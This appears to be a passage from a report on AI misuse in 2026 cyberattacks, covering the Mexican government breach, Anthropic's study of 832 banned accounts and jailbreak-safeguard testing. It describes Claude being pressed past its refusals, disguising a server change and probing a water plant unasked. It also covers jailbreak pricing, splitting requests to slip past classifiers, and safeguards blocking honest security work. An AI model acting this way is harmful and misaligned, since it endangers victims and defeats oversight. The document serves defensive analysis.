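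Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, writes that Claude resisted some requests throughout the campaign. It questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation and declined to write particular tools. An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that Claude occasionally refused after the campaign had begun. Trend Micro found that it often refused when a prompt explicitly identified the target as a government body, but that the attacker got around this after repeated attempts. But Claude also came to help with what it had first objected to. In one case SOCRadar describes, it altered a server to gain full control of it and then disguised the change.

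The later refusals must have delayed the attacker, but these accounts contain no report of them saving a victim. Trend Micro and SOCRadar attribute the attacker's failures to the victims' own security.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The statement does not suggest that the company's own monitoring had caught the campaign first, as it had with GTG-1002. Bloomberg gives no date for the bans. If they followed Gambit's warning, they probably came too late to protect most of the data, since Dragos reports that Gambit recovered the material in late February, after the intrusions had ended.

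Anthropic also said that it feeds examples of misuse back into Claude, and that a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes probes that can disrupt misuse. Probes are a sensible response to this failure because they don't depend on the model refusing. Anthropic's representative did not say that the probes would have stopped this attacker.

### The second provider's model

Bloomberg reported in February that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. The attacker asked it how to move through the networks, which passwords would open which systems, and how likely the victims were to notice. Paganini goes further, writing that the attacker switched when Claude stopped being helpful. On that account, an attacker refused by one company's model moves to a competitor's.

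The April report describes a more organised process, in which a custom program collected information from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers and sent it to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, through the company's API. The model returned 2,597 structured reports, which the attacker gave to Claude to guide the next steps. Both descriptions may be true of different moments, but OpenAI's role seems to have been mostly analysing the collected information while Claude worked on the intrusion itself.

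OpenAI said in February that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply with them, and that it had banned the accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, which a model that refused every request could not have produced. Read literally, however, the statement covers only the attempts that OpenAI had identified, and it came six weeks before Gambit published the technical report. A request to summarise a server's settings also looks much like an administrator's daily work, so the model may have been unlikely to refuse it and the company unlikely to notice it. OpenAI could resolve the discrepancy by checking its API records.

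AI largely wrote the program that connected the two models, if two descriptions refer to the same software. Live Science mentions a tool of 17,550 lines that passed the stolen data to OpenAI's model. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a program of about 17,000 lines that served as the centre of the operation after each break-in, and concludes that Claude wrote all of it. Neither provider could have seen the whole attack from its own records, because Anthropic had the conversations about breaking in, while OpenAI had the server descriptions and the questions attached to them.

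### What the models added to old weaknesses

The agencies had weak defenses. The attacker had 20 exploits for 20 catalogued flaws, and SOCRadar lists unsupported software, reused passwords and networks with too few internal barriers. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) also points to poor management of login details. A skilled intruder with enough time could presumably have entered the same networks without a language model. Thomson Reuters observes that the cybersecurity provisions of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, set no minimum level of security for governments.

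One way to see what a model changes is to write the number of networks an attacker enters as

N = (T / c) · p,

where T is the attacker's working time, c is the time spent on each target, and p is the share of targets with a weakness that the attacker is able to use. Better security lowers p, and where p is zero no amount of speed helps. A model mainly lowers c.

There is good evidence that AI reduced the time and effort the attacker needed. Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker over 34 sessions, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands in response, or about five per prompt. Claude generated roughly 75% of the commands that the attacker ran remotely. This figure doesn't measure how much of the decision-making Claude did, but Gambit's count is more clearly defined than Anthropic's figure for GTG-1002. While the attacker was trying to get into the tax authority, Claude revised one program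 eight times in seven minutes. Dragos found that the attacker's software for controlling captured machines went from a basic version to a professional one within two days, and estimates that such work would traditionally take days or weeks.

Claude probably also raised p by filling gaps in the attacker's knowledge. The attacker asked it to explain unfamiliar systems and asked which other parts of the government might hold identity records. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, took the questions about records as a sign that some of the intrusions were opportunistic.

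The clearest example comes from Monterrey's water utility. Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial control systems, reviewed more than 350 files from that intrusion at Gambit's request. The attacker had entered the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server linking the office network to the equipment that monitors and controls the plant, though nobody had asked it to look for such a link. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems. Claude itself identified what the server was for, judged it a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried to guess the password.

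The guesses failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The firm stresses that Claude used only well-known methods and that current models add no new ways of attacking industrial equipment. This makes its account more credible, because Dragos sells protection for such equipment and could benefit from exaggerating the threat. It still worries that an intruder looking for documents may now discover within hours that the network connects to a water plant.

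SOCRadar describes the utility as the victim that resisted, and credits its regular updates and careful handling of passwords. Dragos calls the intrusion into the utility's office network significant. Both can be right if the attacker got in but couldn't get much further, which would also explain the small losses there. Trend Micro saw the same pattern elsewhere in the campaign, where the agent failed against well-secured organisations because it found no route from the first machine to the others.

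Trend Micro describes an attacker who stayed closely involved, using the agent mostly as an assistant, watching its work and interrupting when it went the wrong way. The 1,088 prompts average about 120 for each of the nine public bodies, while GTG-1002's operators made only a handful of main decisions per target. A prompt is a much smaller step than a decision, but the difference suggests that the attacker in the Mexican breach relied less on scaffolding and more on steady supervision.

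The attacker's skill is harder to judge. The attacker carelessly left records of the crime on an open server and was not an expert, needing even basic systems explained. But the attacker had prepared the project a month ahead, with instructions already written, and managed to keep two models working on the same operation. "Low-skilled" seems fair for the attacker's grasp of industrial systems but perhaps too harsh for the campaign as a whole.

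### Wider attacks and later ones

In the week before Gambit's first publication, Amazon's researchers reported that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network. According to VentureBeat, the group spoke Russian and reached devices in 55 countries in five weeks, which works out to about 17 devices a day. It spread its effort much more widely than the attacker in the Mexican breach, who spent weeks thoroughly compromising a few networks. This is what one would expect from the formula above when c becomes small, because an attacker can then try many targets even if most of them turn out to be secure.

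A captured firewall, however, only gives an intruder a position at the edge of a network. The intruder still has to do the harder work of exploring it, so the number of firewalls captured should not be read as the number of thefts. The same caution applies to a case from June 2026, in which an amateur reportedly entered 14 companies. Estimating uplift requires knowing both how many systems an attacker broke into and how many the same person could have broken into with ordinary tools.

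Similar attacks continued in the region after the attacker's accounts were banned. In April 2026, Trend Micro found a second group using an AI agent against financial organisations in Brazil. Its methods closely resembled those used in Mexico, but it wrote in Portuguese, and Trend Micro treats it as separate. The firm could not tell which model the group used.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion in the same month at a transport organisation, part of a campaign that also affected Mexican federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 discusses this campaign alongside Gambit's findings but doesn't explicitly say that the same attacker was responsible. The intruders repeatedly failed to copy a protected password file, and Unit 42 believes they relied on commercial models to write the scripts that finally worked.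 The attackers were also running a chat interface for language models on their own server, which is stronger evidence of AI use than the trial and error, since people also work that way without AI.

The attackers had left that server open to the internet too. Gambit, Trend Micro and Unit 42 all based their findings on material that attackers had failed to protect. Attackers who used the same models but secured their servers would have left far less evidence.

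## What 832 banned accounts show, March 2025 to March 2026

The Mexican breach shows how one attacker used two models, but one case can't show what most attackers ask for. The best public evidence of that comes from a June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues, which classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The study's counts of what these users wanted are fairly informative. Its claim that the users became more dangerous during the year is harder to assess, because it depends on a risk score that Anthropic designed and on how good the company was at catching people at the time.

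### How Anthropic chose and coded the accounts

Automatic safeguards and Anthropic's own investigators found the accounts. The company banned more than these 832 accounts that year, but the study kept only those with enough detail about the activity to classify it. For each account, Anthropic summarized what the user had done, extracted the attack methods from the summary and matched them to entries in version 18 of MITRE's catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. About 99% of the observations matched entries in the catalogue's section on company networks, and the rest matched entries in its section on mobile devices.

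The study seems to have counted each technique once per account rather than once per request, since the total works out to about 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. If so, someone who asked for one disguised program and someone who asked for a hundred look the same in the data. The count also excludes anything that a summary left out.

An account is also not necessarily one person, though Guru and colleagues treat accounts and people as equivalent. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign, had spread its work over many accounts.

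Only Anthropic has the accounts' conversations, so no one else could repeat its classification of the accounts. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecommunications company, analyses an earlier version of the data with 793 accounts over 11 months. But Anthropic had already classified those accounts, so Verizon's analysis doesn't test the classification.

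### What the users wanted

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack capabilities of any kind | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Writing malicious software, the main part of the row above | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
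| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

The most common goal was hiding from defenders, and 84.4% of the accounts sought help with some form of it. The later stages of an intrusion (gaining higher permissions, moving between machines, taking data out and causing damage) were much rarer, together making up 8.7% of all observations. Moving between machines alone made up 0.7%.

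The numbers broadly support the view of Guru and colleagues that most attackers use models to prepare an attack. But the users of more than half of the accounts asked for help collecting data from compromised machines, which seems odd if most of the work is preparation.

*What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by describing this as data from the attackers' own systems, but the study describes it as data harvested from compromised systems. The coding more likely reflects what a program is meant to do. A user who asks for a program that steals files would then count as collecting data, even if the program never reached a victim. If so, the table is better evidence of the features attackers wanted in their software than of the attacks they carried out.

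Cardiet and colleagues argue that companies can't see attackers preparing and should therefore watch for what happens after a break-in. Their employer, Vectra AI, sells software that does this by detecting intruders inside a network. They are still right that companies can't see the preparation, since a victim can't observe someone writing a program on a computer elsewhere.

About 80% of the accounts misused the coding agent Claude Code. Most of these users wanted malicious software, and writing software is the product's ordinary purpose, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% used the agent to carry out attacks.

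### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave each account between 0 and 100 points on a scale that it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. The score is the sum of three parts:

score = T + V + I

T stands for threat and is worth up to 35 points. It covers how clear the user's bad intent was, how skilled the user seemed, whether other intelligence pointed to a known attacker, and what the user did to avoid detection. Claude grades the user's skill from their prompts and use of tools.

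V, for vulnerability, also has a maximum of 35. It measures how far the model could enable the harm that the user asked for, whereas in security work "vulnerability" usually means a flaw in the victim's system. The score also depends on the product, and coding agents and the API earn the most points because they let users automate an attack.

I stands for impact and has a maximum of 30 points. Anthropic's classifiers and investigators assess both actual and potential consequences.

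Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one essential ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserved attention, and multiplication is awkward for that purpose because one low part can pull down the whole score even when the others are high. The invented cases below show this effect. The last column is the product of the three parts, each divided by its maximum, times 100.

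| Invented case | T | V | I | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: working malicious software, no known victim | 25 | 28 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| B: crude program, one small victim | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 9 |
| C: theft from a company, little help from the model | 20 | 15 | 18 | 53 | 15 |

Multiplying the scores puts case A at the bottom, level with a user who did nothing, although A has a finished weapon and plainly means to use it. Adding them gives A 53 points, more than B. This matters because an impact of zero often means only that nobody has found a victim yet. Guru and colleagues give a second example, an inexperienced user who means no harm but accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting. The company would still want to know about the exploit.

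Cases A and C both score 53, but the actor in C has robbed someone and the actor in A, as far as anyone knows, has not. Because the score is a sum, a high value on one part can compensate for a low value on another, and the total can't distinguish harm done from harm made possible. Guru and colleagues accept this and say that their scores measure how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The score is therefore a reasonable way to sort an investigator's queue, but it is a poor measure of damage and doesn't directly measure uplift.

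### Skill, breadth and the score of 100

Security teams have traditionally judged attackers by their technical skill and how many techniques they can use, but neither predicted the score well. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, after Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade to avoid comparing it with itself. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, which is about 8% for skill and 7% for the number of techniques.

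One explanation is that the model now supplies much of the skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. That gap is small for people whose unaided abilities presumably differed a great deal.

The weak correlation may also have simpler explanations. Claude's grades are estimates from what people typed, and errors in those estimates weaken their correlation with other measures. The study left out accounts with too little detail, which probably removed many of the most trivial cases and narrowed the range of skill. Technique counts can rise quickly, because one ordinary malicious program might use four techniques by disguising itself, disabling security tools, copying files and sending them away. Several low-risk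 accounts had more than 30 techniques.

The correlations are good evidence that the number of techniques is a poor warning sign. They are weaker evidence that skill no longer matters, because Anthropic estimated both the skill grade and the score it did not predict.

Work inside a network was associated with high scores. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted the score as well. Stealing stored passwords and logging in with real accounts were two of the activities that were three to five times more common among the highest-risk users than in the whole sample. Those ratios may rest on very few people, because less than 1% of the 793 accounts in the version of the data that Verizon analysed, so at most seven, rated high or critical.

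GTG-1002 was the most extreme case, with a score of 100, which requires full marks on all three parts. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is nearly twice the median number of techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many.

Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the group's scaffolding, which surely raised the vulnerability part. But the group also had suspected state backing, hid its tracks and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets, all of which would have raised the other two parts even without automation. One such case isn't enough to separate the effect of the scaffolding from that of the other factors. Still, a defender who looked only at the list of techniques would not have picked this group out.

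### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, which Anthropic describes as a 1.7-fold increase.

Few accounts rated high or critical, so almost all of those rated "medium or higher" were medium. The rise therefore came mostly from accounts crossing the line between low and medium. If scores cluster near that line, a modest change can move many accounts across it. For example, if scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, adding about six points to every account would produce the whole rise.

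Better detection could also explain some of the increase, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 low-risk and 500 medium-risk users misuse Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 20% of each group in the first half, it bans 200 low-risk and 100 medium-risk users, so 33% of the banned accounts are medium-risk. If it catches 51% of medium-risk users in the second half but still 20% of low-risk users, that share rises to 56% even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

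For detection to explain the entire rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching medium-risk users relative to low-risk ones. An improvement that large is conceivable. Much of Anthropic's work on classifiers after the GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 cases took place in the second half of the study period.

The models also improved during the year. The vulnerability part of the score reflects what the model can enable, so the same request could score higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from changes in Claude rather than in its users.

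The best evidence that users did change comes from their requests. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and those for help with automatic data theft rose by 6.2%. Requests for help developing attack capabilities fell by 12%, and those for help with deceptive emails fell by 8.6%. It isn't clear whether these are percentage points or percentages of the earlier figures, but either way the changes fit a move towards work after the break-in. Guru and colleagues also report seeing more people of low and middling skill use Claude in live operations. Yet they describe the shift as subtle, the most common techniques hardly changed, and the median was 16 in both halves. The shift therefore seems too small to explain the 1.7-fold rise in risk ratings by itself. All of these causes probably contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each one did.

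The study also claims that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a sample that Anthropic selected for its level of detail can't establish that.

Selection affects the other results in both directions. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm, notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers, so the data probably understates what the most capable ones do. Cardiet and colleagues expect this gap to grow as providers' improved safeguards push some attackers towards models they can run themselves. Dropping the accounts with little detail, however, probably makes the typical banned user look more active than he was.

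### What Google, OpenAI and Verizon add

Other organisations' 2026 reports offer a partial check on Anthropic's study. Verizon's section on AI misuse uses Anthropic's data, so its agreement with Anthropic about what attackers ask for is not independent confirmation. Verizon does add two comparisons that Anthropic's study lacks.

Verizon looked up how many known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already use each technique that attackers sought help with. The median was 55, and under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI mainly speeds up and spreads methods that defenders already know how to detect, but warns that this judgement might be out of date by publication. It also acknowledges that comparing techniques against an existing catalogue can find rare ones but not new ones.

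Verizon's second comparison is with its own collection of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Among the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, deceptive messages made up 44% and exploiting software flaws 32%. If AI help with these messages made a large difference, one would expect the share of breaches that begin with them to rise, but it has barely changed in several years. Better-written emails may not fool many more employees, although Verizon notes that its data excludes fraud against individuals, where they might work better.

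Exploiting security flaws became the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier by Mishcon de Reya's account. The rise is consistent with attackers getting useful help from models, but it doesn't show that they did. Over the same period, the median time organisations took to fix serious flaws rose from 32 to 43 days, which alone would make exploitation easier.

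Google's evidence is more independent because it comes from misuse of its own model, Gemini, and from break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the May edition of the same series, finds that attackers mostly use models as other users do, to look things up and fix problems.

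This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that malicious software comes first. The difference may come mostly from how the cases were counted. MITRE's catalogue lists hostile acts, so a study that classifies everything by it will miss the most ordinary help, such as explaining why a program won't run. Google also lists 13 catalogue techniques that it saw attackers use AI for. Nine concern researching targets or preparing tools, and most of the others concern hiding. None concerns moving between machines or taking data out, which fits Anthropic's low figures for those stages. However, Google's list consists of examples, and the same report describes attackers using agents against two Asian companies.

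One case in the May report complicates Verizon's conclusion about familiar methods. Google found criminals preparing to use an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration program, and had high confidence that a model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence was in the code, which had textbook explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. MITRE's catalogue lists this kind of work under developing exploits, the same entry that covers reworking an old exploit. A new exploit can therefore appear as a familiar technique in both Anthropic's counts and Verizon's measure of rarity.

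OpenAI's reports from the first half of 2026 add little on intrusion. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, mainly describes scams and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers two influence campaigns and no break-ins. The closest comparison is OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), in which Russian-speaking criminals wanted remote-control software, programs that steal passwords, and ways to avoid detection, much like the top of Anthropic's list. OpenAI's reports are weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is on ChatGPT, because the company picks cases to illustrate patterns and doesn't count them.

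The sources on intrusion agree that attackers mostly want help with research, malicious software and concealment. Anthropic is the only one of the three AI companies that quantifies the different kinds of misuse, but its figures don't show how many accounts it banned in total or how many legitimate users made similar requests.

None of the four organisations counts how many AI-assisted attempts ended in a break-in. Anthropic's impact points combine actual and potential harm. OpenAI bases its estimates of scam losses mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and says it can't verify them. Verizon counts breaches, but a victim can seldom tell whether the intruder used a model. None of them reports how often a model refused these users' requests or complied with them. A provider could publish that figure without access to any victim's network, because its own records contain the requests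 and the answers.

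## How safeguards against cyber misuse were tested and tightened in 2026

Outsiders can't see how often a company's models refuse attackers, but they can send the models harmful requests and count how many are answered. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in July for the American non-profit FAR.AI, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They estimated that an attacker who had their software would need a few hundred dollars to get reliable help with cyberattacks from the leading models of Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They found no reliable method against the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI. By then, security professionals were complaining that Anthropic's safeguards also blocked honest work. Tightening a safeguard tends to block more honest work as well as more attacks, and this trade-off is unusually bad in cybersecurity.

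### Why cyber is harder than biology

Like cybersecurity, biology is dual use. The biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, block some harmless research. Anthropic accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Most cyber intrusions do far less damage than an epidemic would, so blocking as much legitimate work to prevent them is harder to justify.

There is also a lot of honest work to block. Anthropic points out that breaking into systems, gaining higher permissions and writing exploits are part of the daily work of security professionals. Suppose again that ten of 1,000 people who ask for such help are intruders. A classifier that catches 90% of the intruders and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else will stop nine intruders and about 50 honest users. If π is the share of requests that come from intruders, t the share of those that the classifier catches,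 and f the share of honest requests that it wrongly blocks, then the honest share of everything it blocks is

(1 − π)f / ((1 − π)f + πt).

In this invented case, that is 85%. Halving f lowers it only to 73%, because there are so many more honest users.

Anthropic's billing rules hint that its classifiers wrongly block more requests in cybersecurity than in biology. On Opus 5, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories where it wrongly blocks the fewest. As of September 2026, those categories included biology but not cybersecurity.

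Attackers can also split harmful cyber work into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues warn that a safeguard can miss the harm several requests do together, even if it assesses each one perfectly.

The danger of a given answer also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before any other tool could have caused great harm, but finding it today would not help an attacker because every scanner already detects it.

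Still, some cyber requests are plainly harmful. When specialists reviewed FAR.AI's test requests, they mostly agreed about the cyber and biology ones and disagreed more about those involving chemistry and explosives. Cybersecurity is difficult mainly because many requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, and FAR.AI deliberately left these out of its test.

### The price of a jailbreak

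Timm and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, 1,000 at random and 500 with an experienced tester's guidance. They called a jailbreak universal in a domain if it produced usable harmful answers to at least 75% of that domain's requests.

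Their main measure is the amount that an attacker could expect to spend before finding one universal jailbreak. It is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate,

with a correction for candidates that are near-copies of each other. The table gives the estimates for random search.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
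| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is an estimated minimum price for a jailbreak in the cases where no candidate worked, not an amount anyone paid. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would succeed, and the minimum price is calculated from that limit. If FAR.AI had searched longer without success, the figure would therefore have been higher.

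For cyber misuse, the strongest models cost at least 69 times as much to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 and at least 24 times as much as Gemini. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's cyber figure at only $24. This appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, with near-copies counted separately.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Expert guidance produced ten against Grok 4.3 but none against its successor, Grok 4.5. Against cyber misuse, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3. This suggests that SpaceXAI worked on biology first, and that a company can improve its safeguards in one domain without improving them in others.

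Expert guidance also greatly increases the number of jailbreaks found. Across all domains, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini. Of the 500 guided candidates, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

FAR.AI's counts of successful cyber jailbreaks are probably slightly low. When checked against human judgements, its automatic grader missed five of 44 successful jailbreaks and wrongly marked none of the 92 failed ones as successful. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were technically correct, so the price measures access to the model's help, not how useful that help would be.

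The test also differs from the attacks that companies have reported. It used chat requests, whereas GTG-1002 and the attacker in the Mexican breach used agents. It excluded jailbreaks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against strong safeguards but take more resources to run. Its requests were harmful whatever the user's purpose, while GTG-1002 mostly sent Claude small jobs that looked routine. A model could therefore pass the whole test and still help a group like that. It could also pass by refusing every question about security, since the measure doesn't penalize turning away honest users.

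One of the clean results soon needed a qualification. Five days after the leaderboard appeared, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI and is also an author of the leaderboard. FAR.AI itself had warned that finding nothing doesn't prove a model secure.

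FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers, which gives it expertise but means it may be ranking companies it does business with. The four companies received the full report before publication and could correct factual errors. Government bodies and established researchers can also request the full report, so people outside FAR.AI can check the results.

### A minimum standard and the weakest provider

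FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard based on the same techniques. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that the developer's competitors already know how to stop, though passing doesn't certify that a model is safe.

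The recommended defences are also familiar: monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers separately, and training the model to put the developer's rules above the user's instructions. FAR.AI suggests governments could require the standard when they buy AI services. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated work, so a company that starts late may need time to catch up even though the methods are public.

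The case for a common standard rests on what attackers do after a refusal. They can try another company's model, as the attacker in the Mexican breach may have done. If the models were equally useful, the cost of getting help would be the lowest price on offer,

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

where each c is the cost of getting past one provider's safeguards. On FAR.AI's cyber figures, C is $206. Doubling the strength of Claude's safeguards would leave it at $206.

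The models aren't equally useful, though. An attacker who needs the best available model gains less by switching to a weaker one, so strong safeguards on the most capable models still matter. The formula fits routine work better, because many models can do it.

A price also doesn't show how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale meant to account for this. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0, however many kinds of task it works on. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks would probably rate high for range of tasks, but FAR.AI's test can't show how much they add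 to existing tools.

Companies can only fix jailbreaks they know about. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is the most open, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can publish once the timing is agreed. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that such programmes don't suit problems that need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also had the weakest results, though with only four companies this could easily be a coincidence.

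### Judging a request by what it would enable

FAR.AI tested whether safeguards hold, but did not address what they should refuse. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed a framework for deciding this based on a request's technical content rather than its stated purpose. To develop it, they had security experts write and rate prompts, then look for pairs that received the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers. They added or redefined a criterion each time such a pair was found, and ended up with five criteria.

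In their criteria, Linder and colleagues judge harm by the single answer, because a few capable attackers cause most of the damage, but judge benefit across all users, because help with defence adds up over many small requests.

One of their examples is a harmless request to review an organisation's DNS settings, which tell other computers where to find its website and email servers. The model should suggest settings that make DNS records and email harder to forge, or explain the trade-offs if it isn't sure. The experts rated the request as follows.

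| Criterion | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the answer complete? | None or almost none, the lowest of four levels |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were hostile? | Medium, the third of five |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise would the answer contain? | Practitioner, the third of four |
| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve security? | Significant, the third of four |
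| Expected frequency | How often do legitimate users ask for this? | Quite uncommon, the second of five |

The medium risk rating presumably reflects what someone could do with control of these settings, such as cutting off a company's email. But the answer would complete almost none of an attack and would clearly help a defender.

A provider still has to turn the ratings into a decision, and Linder and colleagues give three sample policies. Two of them allow the DNS request. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it blocks this one. Linder and colleagues say this policy would certainly block too much. In this example, a provider that considers only the worst possible outcome would turn away someone trying to secure a mail server.

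The framework is useful because it makes such choices visible, but it needs more work before it can serve as a safeguard. Experts rated the prompts by hand and sometimes disagreed, especially about how often legitimate users make a request. Providers would need to assign the ratings automatically. The framework also does not distinguish between writing a program and running it against a live system. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction, which may matter more for agents than any of the five criteria.

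### Automatic blocking and its error rates

Anthropic tightened its safeguards in several steps during 2026. In February it added probes to Claude and, according to Fortune (2026), expanded its ability to block traffic it judged malicious. The company immediately warned in a post that this would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026).

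In April, Anthropic began testing automatic blocking of prohibited and high-risk cyber requests on Claude Opus 4.7. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the company wanted to learn from a less capable model before releasing its stronger Mythos-class models more widely. Anthropic also experimented with training Opus 4.7 to be worse specifically at cyber tasks.

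Anthropic released the stronger model in June in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) describes them as the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use. When a classifier on Fable 5 is triggered, a less capable model can answer instead.

Fable 5's cyber classifiers sort requests into four groups. Anthropic prohibits work such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, which helps attackers far more than defenders. The company also blocks high-risk work that honest professionals do every day, including authorised testing of networks and writing exploits, until it can better restrict access to trusted users. Lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, is often allowed. Fixing known flaws, examining logs and analysing malicious software count as benign, and the classifiers should allow them.

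In practice, Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. It calls the harmless requests this blocks a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. As in the content-based approach, the decision to block depends on what an action offers each side. For authorised testing, however, Anthropic says that what matters is who is doing the work and with what permission, which the content can't show.

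The published evidence on attacks that safeguards miss covers only particular tests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that outsiders who were offered rewards for breaking Fable 5's safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. After a disputed jailbreak led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use that technique, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

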